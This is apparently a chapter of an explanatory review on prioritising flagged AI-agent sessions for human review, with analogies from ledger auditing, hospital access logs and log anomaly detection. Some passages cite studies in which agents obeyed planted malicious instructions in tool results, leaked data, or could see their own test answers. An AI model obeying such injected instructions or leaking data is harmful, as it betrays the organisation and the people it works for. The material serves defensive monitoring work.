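A slower model or a person with a checklist can screen the 202 flagged sessions before anyone investigates them. Suppose this second stage keeps 90% of the bad sessions and 2% of the harmless ones.

| | Bad sessions per day | Harmless sessions per day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 2 | 19,998 | 0.01% |
| After the first stage | 1.8 | 200 | 0.9% |
| After the second stage | 1.62 | 4 | 29% |

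It is easier to see what happened in odds:

bad flags : false flags = (bad sessions : harmless sessions) × (recall ÷ false-positive rate)

The first stage multiplies the odds by 90, from 1:9,999 to about 1:111. The second multiplies them by 45, to about 1:2.5, which is a probability of 29%. Two mediocre detectors in sequence can therefore match a single detector that nobody knows how to build, one with 81% recall and a false-positive rate of about 1 in 5,000.

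However, recall falls from 90% to 81%. The first stage drops a bad session every five days on average, and the second stage never receives it. A more careful second stage can't recover these sessions, so it makes sense to set the first threshold loosely and let the second stage filter out the extra false flags.

The multiplication also assumes that the second stage's mistakes are independent of the first's. But the first stage has already flagged the 200 harmless sessions that reach the second. If both stages flag the first use of a tool, the second might keep 40% of these sessions instead of 2%. Reviewers would then get 80 false flags a day, and precision would be 2%.

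*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) gives data on such shared mistakes. Two language models scanned 298 agent transcripts for signs that the agent could see the answers to its own test. Human graders judged 17 of GPT-5.4's 35 flags correct, and 15 of Claude Sonnet 4.6's 29. The models shared 16 flags, 12 of them correct, so requiring agreement raised precision from about half to 75%. If their errors had been independent, they would have shared about one false flag instead of four, and precision would have been over 90%. These counts are small, but one would expect models that read the same text to share some errors. Requiring two runs of the same model to agree raised precision even less.

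A company that runs two detectors side by side, so that each can catch what the other misses, gains less if they tend to miss the same runs. Naagarajan and Streif compared a detector that reads the agent's internal activations with one that reads its text. Of the 144 failed runs, one missed 64 and the other 54. Both missed 36 of the runs, compared with the 24 expected if their misses were independent.

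### What AUROC hides

A team that can read 100 sessions a day cares about the top 100 places in the queue. Recall within the budget is the share of that day's bad sessions that appear in those places. Precision within the budget is the share of those 100 sessions that are bad. With 2 bad sessions a day, even a perfect ranking has a precision of only 2%. It is fairer to compare a ranking's precision with that of reading 100 sessions at random, which would be 0.01% on average.

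AUROC can favor the less useful of two detectors because it averages over the whole queue, including the thousands of sessions that nobody reads. A detector that always puts about 200 harmless sessions ahead of each bad one has an AUROC of 0.99, because 200 is 1% of the harmless sessions, yet the team never reaches a bad session. If another detector puts half of the bad sessions at the very top and scatters the other half at random, its AUROC is 0.75, but the team finds one bad session a day on average.

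Gao found a real case of this in tests of agents whose tool results contained planted malicious instructions. One detector had an AUROC of 0.92, yet at a threshold set for 5% false alarms it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed the instructions. The comparison is a little harsh, because Gao calculated the AUROC over single runs but applied the 5% limit to groups of up to ten runs, and the resulting threshold was so strict that it flagged no harmless cases either. Still, an operator who had seen only the AUROC would have expected the detector to catch some of the 38 cases.

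In another of Gao's tests, a detector had to predict whether a model would refuse a request. Training the detector only for the low false-positive range lowered its AUROC from 0.934 to 0.918 but raised its recall from 78% to 81% at a threshold meant for 10% false alarms. Its actual false-positive rate also fell, from 8.7% to 6.7%. Gao treats this as exploratory, because he had already inspected the test results, and a similar attempt for a 5% limit lowered recall.

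The review budget should also specify whether it counts calls or sessions, because reviewers usually open a whole session while many detectors score single calls. Gao shows that a 5% false-positive rate per call becomes 40% per task if the task contains ten calls with independent chances of a false alarm, and 64% if it contains twenty. In practice, flags tend to cluster, which reduces this effect. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tests a detector for calls in which an agent leaks data, where 24% of the flagged calls were real leaks. At a flag rate of 5% of calls, 59% of episodes contained at least one flag, compared with about 69% if the flags had been independent. Reviewing 5% of calls could therefore mean opening more than half of all sessions.

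### From rarity to expected harm

Precision treats all bad sessions as equally bad. To rank by risk, a team multiplies two numbers:

expected harm = probability that the session is harmful × harm if it is

Suppose restarting a test server has a 0.02 probability of being harmful, and the harm would be 1, because a colleague would lose an hour of work. Changing a supplier's bank account has a probability of only 0.001, but the harm would be 100. The expected harms are 0.02 and 0.1, so the bank account change ranks first, even though the restart is twenty times as likely to be harmful.

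The team has to convert an anomaly score into a probability of harm. It can do this by looking up earlier sessions with similar scores and counting how many turned out to be bad. If 1 of 1,000 did, the estimate is 0.001. But with only one bad case, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.000025 to 0.0056, so the expected harm of the bank change could be between 0.0025 and 0.56, and at the lower end it would rank below the restart.

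Review time can also change the order. If checking the bank account takes a ten-minute phone call and checking the restart takes one minute, the call addresses 0.01 units of expected harm per minute and the restart check addresses 0.02. A team short of time would therefore check the restart first. Gao writes the general objective as the benefit of detections minus the costs of false alarms and monitoring, but did not measure these costs in his experiments.

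The harm figure usually has to come from a rough scheme. If the log includes content, three properties of an action are fairly easy to grade: whether someone can undo it, how sensitive the exposed data is, and whether the effects reach outside the organisation. As an invented example, a scheme might multiply these three grades.

| Grade | Undoing it | Data exposed | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | minutes of work | none or public | one team |
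| 3 | days of work | internal documents | the whole company |
| 10 | impossible | personal data or passwords | outsiders |

The restart gets 1 × 1 × 1 = 1. The bank change gets 10 × 1 × 10 = 100. It exposes no data, but the money goes to an outsider and is unlikely to come back. Emailing a customer file to a stranger gets 1,000.

Reversibility also affects how quickly someone must look. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* explains that acting on every signal wastes effort because so many are false, while ignoring signals makes the detector useless. It proposes waiting-time policies. With the bank account, waiting does no damage until the next payment run, because an employee can restore the old number. Waiting doesn't help with the customer file because, as Pramod and colleagues point out, nobody can recall stolen data. They therefore credit a monitor only if its first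 flag comes between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the attacker's goal. A queue that people read the next morning suits harms that take effect slowly. For other harms, the company has to hold the action until someone approves it, or accept that a review can only limit the consequences.

One objection is that all these grades are guesses, with no clear reason to give the bank change 100 rather than 30. Severity is hard to grade even with a written rubric. Mohl and colleagues graded flaws in agent tests from 0 to 3 and concede that the significance of a violation always involves subjective judgement. The agreement of single model scanners with the human grades ranged from 0.15 to 0.75, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When three grades are multiplied, an error of one step in each can change the product about thirtyfold.

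But leaving harm out is also a guess, and a poor one, because it gives a server restart and a stolen payment the same weight. In practice, errors in the grades matter only if they change the order. In the example above, the bank change stays ahead of the restart unless its harm is below 20, so a figure of 30 gives the same order as 100. A team can move each grade up or down a step, re-rank its queue, and see which sessions stay near the top. The order of the others depends mostly on the grading scheme.

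### Reading sessions that nobody flagged

The figures above took recall as known, but a real team has to estimate it from a random sample of unflagged sessions. As a rough rule, if n random sessions contain no bad ones, the true rate of bad sessions is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, because a higher rate would produce a clean sample less than 5% of the time. Mohl and colleagues use this reasoning to calculate that 59 clean transcripts rule out a rate above 5%. If the reader notices only 80% of violations, about 75 clean transcripts are needed, and if the reader notices only 50%, about 120 are needed.

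The numbers are much larger for rare harm. In the earlier two-stage system, with a budget of 100 sessions a day, about 6 places go to flagged sessions and 94 to random ones. In a 30-day month, the reviewers find 49 bad sessions through flags and read 2,820 random sessions, probably all harmless. This rules out a rate of missed bad sessions above about 1 in 940. But the month has 600,000 sessions, so the flags could still have missed up to 640 bad ones, and recall could be anywhere from 7% to 100%.

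Showing that recall is at least 75% would require a sample of about 110,000 sessions with no missed cases, which would take more than three years at 94 sessions a day. *SemReuse* (2026), a work on database queries, calculates the number of misses that a recall target allows as the cases found × (1 − target) ÷ target. Here that is 49 × 0.25 ÷ 0.75, or about 16 misses in 600,000 sessions, and the 3/n rule converts that rate into the sample size. The sample probably wouldn't be free of misses, though, because at the system's true recall of 81% it would contain two on average.

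Estimating recall directly is no easier. Mohl and colleagues recommend about 100 confirmed bad cases. Finding that many means screening 1,000 transcripts if 10% are bad, but a million sessions if only 2 in 20,000 are, which is everything the company's agents do in 50 days.

The usual remedy is to sample more heavily where misses are likely. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) explains that estimates from plain random sampling are unbiased but have high variance when defects are rare. Mohl and colleagues split their transcripts into flagged and unflagged groups and aimed to read 25 from each group per benchmark. They weighted each transcript by the inverse of its chance of selection, so a transcript with a 1-in-40 chance counted as 40.

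In the two-stage system, the best place to look for missed bad sessions is among those the second stage rejected. Each day it rejects 196 harmless sessions and 0.18 bad ones, so bad sessions are about 90 times as common there as among the sessions that neither stage flagged. Reading 94 rejected sessions a day would turn up a missed one roughly every 12 days, compared with about every three years for the same number of never-flagged sessions. A team can learn within months how much its second stage misses, but the first stage's misses remain almost entirely undetected. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which searches police crash reports for harm to pregnant women, faces the same limit. It corrects its counts only among reports that passed a first keyword filter, because at a prevalence near one in a thousand the corrected count would be meaningless, and it estimates the filter's recall separately.

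If bad cases are more common, reading unflagged ones can also catch a useful number of them. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates the review of American food-benefit payments. When the AI flagged 60% of detectable errors, reviewers met the error target in 17 jurisdictions by checking only flagged cases, and in 25 by also checking unflagged cases in the ordinary way. With 2 bad sessions in 20,000, random reading will rarely catch either, but it can still reveal a common kind of harm that the detector was not built to score.

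A company that can't wait three years for a recall figure can stage harmful sessions and count how many the detector flags. This takes days, but it measures recall only for attacks that the company's staff thought of.

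## Field studies: how auditors rank ledger entries and hospital record accesses

A company's general ledger resembles an AI agent's action log. Each journal entry records a transaction, with the accounts it affects, the amount, the dates and the person who entered it. A large company makes hundreds of thousands of entries a year, and auditors can examine only a few in detail, so they have to choose which to read first.

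### What makes a journal entry suspect

In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for audits of listed companies. Its standard *AS 2401* requires auditors to test journal entries for fraud and lists five characteristics that improper entries often have. Most of these characteristics have a rough counterpart in an agent's log.

| Characteristic in AS 2401 | What is unusual | Possible counterpart for an agent |
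|---|---|---|
| Uses unrelated, unusual or seldom-used accounts | the object, or a combination of objects | first use of a tool, as in record 3 |
| Comes from someone who doesn't usually make entries | the actor | an invoice agent restarts a server |
| Comes at or after the end of the period, with little or no explanation | the timing, and a missing reason | a restart without a ticket, as in record 4 |
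| Has no account number | a missing field | a call without a session number |
| Contains round numbers or a consistent ending | the content | identical amounts in many payments |

The international counterpart is *ISA 240 (Revised), The Auditor's Responsibilities Relating to Fraud* (2025), from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). It applies to financial periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026. The AUASB's *Additional Considerations that May Inform the Auditor When Selecting Journal Entries*, an appendix to the Australian version of the standard, includes the same five characteristics. It also suggests looking at entries made by people with administrator access and by employees who have left or changed jobs.

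Both standards leave the selection to the auditor's judgement. They list characteristics that improper entries often have, but don't give the number of proper entries that share them, so nobody can calculate precision from the standards alone. The list records professional experience, which has some value, but it doesn't measure how well these characteristics predict fraud.

The IAASB's international standard also has two requirements that deal with problems a score can't solve. Auditors must obtain evidence that the list of entries is complete, since a missing entry can't be selected. They must also include some unpredictability in their choice of audit procedures. An accountant who knows that the auditors always read the largest entries can split a false entry into smaller ones, and unpredictable checks make this riskier.

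### Rare values and rare combinations

In *Detection of Anomalies in Large-Scale Accounting Data using Deep Autoencoder Networks*, Schreyer, Sattarov and colleagues (2017) tried to replace such lists with a score learned from the ledger. They distinguish global anomalies, which contain a rare value such as a seldom-used account or an unusual posting time, from local anomalies, which are rare combinations of common values. Das and Schneider's ratio picks out the local kind.

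The auditors and forensic accountants whom Schreyer and colleagues consulted tended to associate global anomalies with error rather than fraud. Traditional tests catch this kind, along with many harmless year-end adjustments and reversed entries. The researchers consider local anomalies a greater fraud risk, because people who commit fraud try to imitate regular activity. This argument is plausible, but the study has no confirmed frauds to test it against.

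Their detector is an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it. They first convert each field of an entry into a row of zeros with a single 1 that marks the field's value. In one of their two ledgers, this turns an entry into 401 numbers. The network compresses these to 3 numbers and has to rebuild all 401 from those. Because it can't memorise every entry, it learns the ledger's regular patterns, such as which account usually goes with which type of document.

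If invoices of a certain type nearly always go to account 4100 but one goes to account 7300, the network might put 0.9 in the position for 4100, where the entry has a 0, and 0.05 in the position for 7300, where the entry has a 1. The squared errors are 0.81 and 0.90. A position that the network rebuilds to within 0.02 has a squared error of at most 0.0004. The entry's reconstruction error is the average squared error over all positions, which the researchers rescale so that the lowest in the ledger is 0 and the highest is 1. The error will be high even if both accounts are common, because the network predicted the other one.

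The final anomaly score adds a second term for the frequency of each individual value:

score = α × reconstruction error + (1 − α) × frequency term

The frequency term sums ln(1 + share of entries with this value) over the fields and rescales the total to run from 0 to 1. The printed formula is wrong because common values raise the anomaly score. A value that occurs in half of all entries adds 0.41 to the sum, while one that occurs in 1 of 1,000 adds 0.001. With the study's α of 0.3 and threshold of 0.01, nearly every ordinary entry would count as an anomaly, which is far from the reported results. Anyone who reuses the score should first subtract the frequency term from 1.

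The data came from two companies' SAP accounting systems, each covering a full financial year. The researchers checked that the data were complete by reconciling the ledger balances with the system's trial balance. Agent logs usually lack a second record like this. The researchers had no list of real frauds, so they planted two kinds of artificial anomalies. Global anomalies contain values that the original ledger never used, and local anomalies contain combinations of values that never occurred in it.

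| | Ledger A | Ledger B |
|---|---|---|
| Entry lines | 307,457 | 172,990 |
| Planted global anomalies | 55 | 50 |
| Planted local anomalies | 40 | 50 |
| Lines flagged by the deepest network | 482 | 1,080 |
| Precision on planted anomalies | 20% | 9% |

The deepest network flagged every planted anomaly in both ledgers. A network with one hidden layer also caught them all, but flagged 19,233 lines in ledger A and 49,897 in ledger B. Depth evidently helped the network learn which entries were ordinary.

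The perfect recall is less impressive than it looks because the researchers considered only networks that achieved it. A real audit team can't choose a network this way, since it doesn't know which entries are bad. The planted anomalies may also be unusually easy to find, because a value that never occurs in the original ledger is as rare as possible. Someone who wants to hide a payment would choose an account that the company uses every day.

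A team that can review only a fixed number of entries might prefer a shallower network. In ledger A, the 95 highest-scoring entries included 66 planted anomalies with the deepest network and 75 with a shallower one. In ledger B, the top 100 included 42 with the deepest network and 74 with a shallower one. The deepest network is the better choice only if reviewers must find every planted anomaly and will keep reading until they do.

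The study also compared the autoencoder with older methods, tuning each to catch all the planted anomalies. On ledger A, the autoencoder needed 167 flags, and a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around the bulk of the data, needed 343. Both had an AUROC of 0.9999. A method based on how densely other entries surround each entry had an AUROC of 0.998 and needed 1,901 flags. At two minutes per entry, reviewing its flags would take almost 58 hours longer than reviewing the autoencoder's, although their AUROCs differ by only about 0.002.

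All these precision figures count every genuine entry as a false alarm, even if an auditor would want to know about it. When the researchers reviewed the genuine entries that the deepest network had flagged, they found that most of the global anomalies merely involved rare suppliers or currencies. But they also found entries in the wrong account and entries with no currency, which pointed to weak controls at the company. The local anomalies included shipments invoiced in an unexpected currency and rent payments that differed slightly from the usual amount. Auditors who gave initial feedback considered these relevant. The study doesn't report how many flagged entries were errors or whether any were fraud, so it supports little more than the claim that the score finds entries worth asking about.

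### Ninety-eight hits of one kind

Planted anomalies can also mislead if one kind is much easier to find than the rest. In *Machine learning for journal entry testing*, Gronewald, Scherer and Mehdiyev (2026) planted five kinds of anomaly in four real client ledgers, which ranged from 3,461 to 279,975 entries. In their main tests, about 1.5% of entries were anomalies, so a random list of 100 would contain one or two.

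In the largest ledger, an autoencoder and two related methods each placed an average of 98 anomalies among the first 100 entries, which is close to perfect precision. But on average, at least 95.8 of those 98 were the same kind of anomaly, an entry to an account the company had never used before. An auditor with time to review only 100 entries would have learned almost nothing about the other four kinds.

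Gronewald and colleagues attribute this to how the data are encoded. If every account has its own column of zeros and ones, a never-used account gets a column that can't be predicted from the rest of the ledger, so its reconstruction error is large. If the encoding replaces each account with its frequency, the detectors largely miss one type of never-used account, so the choice of encoding can determine which frauds reach the auditor.

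Their alternative measure, fair-share type recall, divides the review budget equally among the kinds of anomaly and gives no credit for anomalies beyond a kind's share. In an invented example with a budget of 100 entries and five common kinds, each kind has a share of 20. A list with 96 anomalies of one kind and 2 of another scores (20/20 + 2/20) ÷ 5, or 0.22. A list with only 33 anomalies, split 14, 9, 6, 3 and 1, scores 0.33. Their result on the largest ledger was similar. A detector that compares each entry with its nearest neighbours found a third as many anomalies as the autoencoder but scored at least 0.284, while the three methods that found 98 anomalies scored at most 0.226. Using this measure changed which detector came first on three of the four client ledgers.

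Equal shares are also a choice that isn't always right. If entries to never-used accounts were the main fraud risk at a company, the auditor might want 96 of them. The measure therefore accepts a weight for each kind, which has to come from the auditor's risk assessment.

Some kinds of anomaly rank low whatever the weights. On a public simulated ledger of 102,429 entries, the nearest-neighbour detector found the most anomalies in the first 1,000 places, but the first case of "cross-linked clearing", an anomaly in how entries relate to one another, came at rank 4,641. A supervised model trained on the correct labels also found no cases of this kind in its first 1,000 entries. This is probably because all these models score one row at a time, and no single row contains the relation. The same problem arises in an agent's log whenever the harm lies in a link between two calls, as it does between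 records 1 and 2.

### Too many exceptions

Continuous auditing means running automated tests on transactions throughout the year, often soon after they happen, instead of sampling them at year-end. Each transaction that fails a test is an exception, which someone is supposed to investigate. Tests are easy to add, and there are soon more exceptions than the staff can investigate.

Even in ordinary annual audits, according to the PCAOB's *Audit Focus* (2025), its staff commonly find that firms auditing smaller public companies fail, without an adequate reason, to test some or all of the entries that met the firms' own fraud criteria. The PCAOB doesn't say how often this happens or why, but long lists of flagged entries are one plausible cause.

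Gronewald, Rombach and colleagues (2026), in *Anomaly Detection in General Ledger Data*, simulated a year of 51,076 transactions at a company that sells garden tools, planted 573 anomalies, and ran four standard tests. The tests flagged the 1,000 largest entries, cash payments above 1,500 euros, late entries, and entries made outside working hours. Together they flagged 10,592 transactions, more than a fifth of the total, with a precision of 5.4%. The tests caught all 573 anomalies, but only because the researchers had planted them among transactions that the tests would flag.

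The researchers then added an isolation forest, which splits the data at random and flags entries that take only a few splits to separate from the rest. Keeping only the transactions that both the tests and the forest flagged cut the false flags from 10,019 to 1,214 but missed 19 anomalies. When the researchers gave the test results to the forest as additional inputs, it found all 573 anomalies with 1,881 false flags, a precision of 23%. A rarity score can therefore shorten a list of rule violations considerably, at least in a simulated company where the researchers designed both the routine transactions and the anomalies.

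Language models can shorten the list of flagged entries further. In *AuditCopilot*, Kadir, Macharla Vasu and colleagues (2025) gave several models each entry's text and numbers, summary statistics for the ledger, and the isolation forest's output. On 5,000 transactions from the same simulated company, 50 of them anomalous, the standard tests produced 942 false flags and the forest produced 169. The best language model, Mistral 8B, produced 12 and missed 2 anomalies. A larger Mistral model produced 711, so a team can't assume that any capable model will be good enough.

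Kadir and colleagues had no confirmed cases for their test on a real ledger. Of its 5,000 entries, they treated the 329 that rule-based tests had flagged as the bad ones. The best model, Gemma 7B, flagged 256 of these and 32 others. These counts measure how well the model agrees with the rules, so if one of the 32 was a theft that the rules had missed, it was counted as a false flag. Kadir and colleagues acknowledge that such labels may inherit the biases of the rules. They also conclude that the forest's output is crucial for precision. Without it, Gemma 7B's false flags rose from 32 to 1,973, but the other two models in that comparison produced slightly fewer.

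Another approach is to rank exceptions by how much auditors trust the rules that produced them. In *Exception Prioritization in the Continuous Auditing Environment*, Li, Chan and Kogan (2016) give each rule a confidence level and use belief functions, a way of combining uncertain evidence, to turn these levels into a suspicion score for each exception. Suppose a payment breaks two independent rules with confidence levels of 0.6 and 0.5. The combined belief that something is wrong is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.8. The method treats the remaining 0.2 as "don't know" rather than as evidence that the payment is fine. This suits auditing because following a rule proves little. However, when rules overlap, the method counts the same evidence twice, as Fisher's method does with correlated p-values.

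Auditors then investigate the top-ranked exceptions, and their findings change the confidence levels. A rule gains influence when it finds real errors and loses influence when it keeps producing false alarms, so a ranking that started from auditors' opinions gradually comes to reflect their results.

Learning from reviewers can also narrow the search, because reviewers label only what the ranking shows them. Gronewald, Scherer and Mehdiyev tested this with a detector that retrains on the auditor's verdicts. On the public ledger, anomalies found per 100 reviews rose from 40 to 68, but the number of kinds found rose only from 2.7 to 3.0 out of eight. A manager who looked only at the hits would overestimate the improvement. The detector had hardly improved on the five kinds it still missed, and it had no verdicts on them to learn from.

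### Who opened the patient's record

Hospitals have a harder time writing rules in advance. An emergency nurse may need the record of any patient who arrives, and a locked record could delay treatment. Many hospitals therefore let clinical staff open most records and rely on later checks to find misuse. The typical offence is snooping, in which an employee reads the record of a neighbour, colleague, former partner or celebrity. The access log shows who opened which record and when, but proper and improper accesses can look identical in it.

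Boxwala and colleagues (2011), in *Using Statistical and Machine Learning to Help Institutions Detect Suspicious Access to Electronic Health Records*, trained models to rank accesses for privacy officers, the staff who investigate suspicious accesses. They extracted 26 features that might indicate a suspicious access from two months of access logs and other organisational data. Privacy officers labelled 1,291 accesses as suspicious or appropriate, and the researchers used these to train a logistic regression and a support vector machine. In cross-validation, which tests a model on cases it wasn't trained on, the AUROC was 0.91 for the regression and 0.95 for the support vector machine.

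The more valuable test used 58 accesses from outside the training data that the institution had separately investigated and found to be inappropriate. Few studies of anomaly detection have any confirmed cases. The regression caught 76% of the 58 accesses, the support vector machine caught 79%, and a simpler baseline caught none.

Still, the sample is small. The support vector machine's 79% is 46 of 58 accesses, with a 95% confidence interval of about 67% to 88%. The test also provides no false-positive rate, because all 58 accesses were improper. The AUROC can't provide one either, because it comes from accesses the researchers selected for labelling, and ordinary traffic may be easier or harder to distinguish from snooping.

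The 58 cases were also ones the institution's usual procedures had already found, and snooping that nobody noticed may look different. The study therefore shows that a model can recover most of the misuse a hospital already knows how to find, but its recall for all misuse is unknown. The model is still useful if it finds the known kinds of misuse sooner or with less work.

### Looking for a reason instead of a rarity

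Fabbri and LeFevre (2011) observe in *Explanation-Based Auditing* that the reason for an access can usually be found elsewhere in the hospital's database. For example, an appointment between Dr Lind and a patient called Moe explains why Dr Lind opened Moe's record. The auditing system filters out the accesses it can explain, and the privacy officer reviews the rest.

The system uses explanation templates, general patterns that a database query can check, such as "the patient has an appointment with the employee who opened the record". Writing them all by hand would be laborious, so the researchers' algorithms search the database for chains of linked tables that lead from the patient to the employee and explain many accesses. Some useful links are missing from the database. For example, Moe's appointment lists Dr Lind but not the nurse who works with her. The system therefore infers groups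 of colleagues from whether they open the same patients' records, so that Moe's appointment can explain the nurse's access too.

On data from the University of Michigan Health System, the method explained over 94% of accesses. That leaves far fewer to review, but a hospital with 100,000 accesses a day could still have up to 6,000 unexplained ones. Many of those will be legitimate. If a doctor phones a colleague for advice, for example, the appointments table may not show why the colleague opened the record.

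This can reverse the ranking that a rarity score would give. A specialist who sees a patient with a new disease does something unusual, but the referral explains it. A clerk who opens a neighbour's record during a normal shift does nothing statistically unusual, but no appointment or referral connects the clerk to the neighbour. The same reasoning would clear record 3 in the invented agent log, the first use of a conversion tool, if the log contained B. Ito's request.

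The weakness is that an explanation shows only that a legitimate reason could exist. If the clerk looks up the neighbour out of curiosity but works in the department treating the neighbour, the appointment explains the clerk's access as well as the doctor's. Broader groups explain more accesses, both proper and improper. To measure this, the researchers added artificial accesses that paired employees with patients at random, and checked how many the templates explained. These random pairs are probably easier to reject than real snooping, because snoops choose people they know, who often live nearby or work in the same building.

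Repeat accesses cause a related problem. Staff often reopen the same record, so a template that accepts an earlier access as the reason for a later one will explain many accesses, including a snoop's second look. First accesses are therefore the better test. Fabbri and LeFevre's later paper, *Explaining Accesses to Electronic Medical Records Using Diagnosis Information* (2013), adds templates based on which departments are responsible for which diagnoses, so that a cancer diagnosis can explain an access by someone in oncology. This doubled the number of first accesses that the system could explain.

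These methods also depend on facts about people. A nurse belongs to one department for years, so both rarity scores and templates can use the department as a stable reference. A shared surname or address can suggest that an employee is looking up a relative. Family ties don't apply to agents, and office-agent works for 40 employees in different departments, so a department match would justify nearly everything it does. For an agent, the closest equivalent to an appointment is the request or ticket that led to the action.

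## Benchmark tests: unsupervised detectors on computer logs

Researchers who work on computer logs share public datasets, called benchmarks, in which someone has labelled the bad parts of the logs. Anyone can run a new detector on the same log and grade it against the same labels. It is harder to compare detectors on data from hospitals and auditors, who seldom know which of their records are bad.

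The detectors in this section are unsupervised, so they train without labelled attacks, and labels are used only to grade the results. This approach suits rare harms, which provide few examples to learn from. According to the review *Deep Learning for Insider Threat Detection* (2020), most methods for catching dishonest employees are unsupervised for this reason. Many of these detectors still need a stretch of log with few or no attacks as a baseline.

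### Predicting the next event

A system call is a program's request to the operating system, for example to open a file. In *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes* (1996), Stephanie Forrest and colleagues proposed that the order of these calls can reveal an attack on a program. Their method lists the short sequences of calls that occur when the program runs normally. It then counts how many sequences in a new run are missing from the list.

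Suppose a normal run consists of open, read, write, close, open, read, close. Sliding a three-call window along this run yields five sequences, such as open-read-write and read-write-close. A new run consists of open, read, open, read, write, close. Each of these calls appears in the normal run, but two of the four windows (open-read-open and read-open-read) are new, so the mismatch rate is 50%. The 1996 version used the same idea but stored pairs of calls at fixed distances instead of whole windows.

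The main test used sendmail, a Unix program that delivers email. Known attacks on it produced mismatches, but often at a rate of only a few percent. A rate that low can indicate an attack only if ordinary runs produce almost no mismatches, which is true of sendmail because the same code handles every message.

The University of New Mexico published traces of this kind, and other researchers reused them. *Anomaly Sequences Detection from Logs Based on Compression* (2011) scores each process with a measure from data compression. On a screen-locking program, the two exploited processes scored more than twice as high as any of the ten normal ones. On a name server, three processes stood out, but at least two of them were harmless parent processes that were rare because they set up the server, which happens only once.

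DeepLog, which Min Du and colleagues published in 2017, replaces the list of sequences with a neural network. It strips the variable parts from each log message, so that "received block 77" and "received block 912" become the same event type. The network trains on normal sessions to predict the next event from the previous ones, typically the last ten. DeepLog flags a new event if it is not among the network's most probable predictions, typically the top nine. One flagged event is enough to flag the session. *ClusterLog* (2023) uses the same kind of rule on logs from a parallel file system, with windows of ten events.

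DeepLog's best-known test used HDFS, a log of a distributed file system running on rented Amazon servers. Each session contains the events for one block of data, and 16,838 of the 575,061 sessions (2.9%) are anomalous. DeepLog trained on less than 1% of the log and reached an F1 score of 0.96. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so both were high.

A fixed number of candidates is a looser test in a log with fewer event types. One common version of HDFS has about 29 event types, so the top nine are almost a third of them. For an agent with 15 tools, a top-nine rule would accept more than half of the tools at every step. It would also accept record 2 in the invented log, because office-agent often changes a supplier's details after reading an email.

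Long sessions are more likely to be falsely flagged here too, because the network makes more predictions on them. If it wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 normal events and these errors are independent, about 1% of average-length HDFS sessions get at least one false flag, compared with 17% of agent sessions with 200 calls.

### Cutting the data at random

Isolation forest, which Fei Tony Liu, Kai Ming Ting and Zhi-Hua Zhou introduced in 2008, does not use the order of actions. It describes each session by a set of numbers, such as how many emails the agent sent and how many files it read. The method takes a random sample of sessions, often 256, picks one of these numbers at random, and splits the sample in two at a random point between that number's lowest and highest values. It splits each part the same way until every session is alone. The number of splits needed to isolate a session is its path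 length, which tends to be short for unusual sessions because they lie far from the others.

The method repeats this with many samples, often 100, and averages the path lengths. The score is:

s = 2^(−E[h] ÷ c(n))

Here E[h] is the session's mean path length and c(n) is the average path length one would expect in a sample of n sessions:

c(n) = 2 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(n − 1)) − 2(n − 1)/n

For n = 256, the sum in brackets is about 6.12, so c is about 10.2. A session with an average path of 4 scores 2^(−4/10.2), or about 0.76. One with an average path of 10.2 scores 0.5, and one with an average path of 14 scores 0.39. The program stops cutting after about eight levels and estimates the rest of the path, which saves time because only short paths matter. The score is not a probability, so 0.76 doesn't mean the session has a 76% chance of being bad.

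Including every number from the log can hide the one that makes a session unusual. Suppose an agent sent between 0 and 9 emails in each of 255 sessions, and 90 in one other session. A random cut between 0 and 90 has a 90% chance of falling above 9, which isolates the odd session immediately. If the email count is the only number used, that session's mean path is about 1.1 and its score is 0.93. If a developer adds nine other numbers that are ordinary for this session, only one cut in ten uses the email count, so the mean path grows to roughly 7 and the score falls to about 0.62.

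Some log entries have no obvious numeric features for a detector to use. *Fine-grained Anomaly Detection in Sequential Data via Counterfactual Explanations* (2022) reports no isolation-forest result for single actions by office workers, because the researchers found it hard to define suitable features for a website visit or a file operation. The same problem would arise for a single tool call by an agent. Counting calls over a whole session is easier, but it discards their order.

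Liu, Ting and Zhou tested isolation forest mostly on tables of numbers, where it was fast and accurate. Results on logs are less consistent. *Fast Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Methods on Software Logs* (Nyyssölä, Mäntylä and Wang, 2026) cites a comparison on HDFS by the developers of AutoLog, a deep autoencoder, who reported an F1 of 0.97 for their own system and 0.61 for isolation forest. Such comparisons tend to favour the new method, perhaps because its developers put less effort into tuning the others.

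### Ranking employees' days

Insider-threat detection looks for employees who steal data or sabotage systems, and its tests most closely resemble the review queue of a team that monitors agents. *Deep Learning for Unsupervised Insider Threat Detection in Structured Cybersecurity Data Streams* (Tuor, Kaplan and colleagues, 2017) ranked user-days, each covering everything one employee does in a day. It used version 6.2 of the CERT dataset, which simulates 4,000 employees over 516 days and contains 135 million events. Experts planted five scenarios of insider misconduct in the log.

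The system turns each user-day into 408 counts, such as the number of files copied from a removable drive between noon and 6 p.m. A neural network gives a probability distribution over these counts, and the anomaly score is the surprisal of the actual counts. The network keeps training as new days arrive. Early scores are high because it has trained on little data, so the system compares each score with a moving average of recent ones. The score is a sum over the counts, so an analyst can see which counts contributed most, for example an unusual number of emails with attachments after midnight.

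Tuor and colleagues assumed that analysts can review a fixed number of user-days per day and recognise every real case they see. The test period contained 20 user-days with planted misconduct. If analysts could review 250 user-days a day, the best sequence network ranked 90% of these 20 high enough for review. At 425 a day, two of the networks and isolation forest reached 100%.

The budget of 250 user-days per day cuts what analysts have to read by 93.5%, which implies a total of about 3,850 per day. Choosing 250 at random would catch 6.5% of the bad ones, so the ranking does about 14 times better than chance. But over the roughly 70 weekdays of the test period, analysts would read about 17,500 user-days to find 18 bad ones, or almost 1,000 for each. At two minutes per user-day, reading 250 a day is more than a full-time job. It is also doubtful that someone who has read 900 harmless user-days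 in a row will recognise the next bad one.

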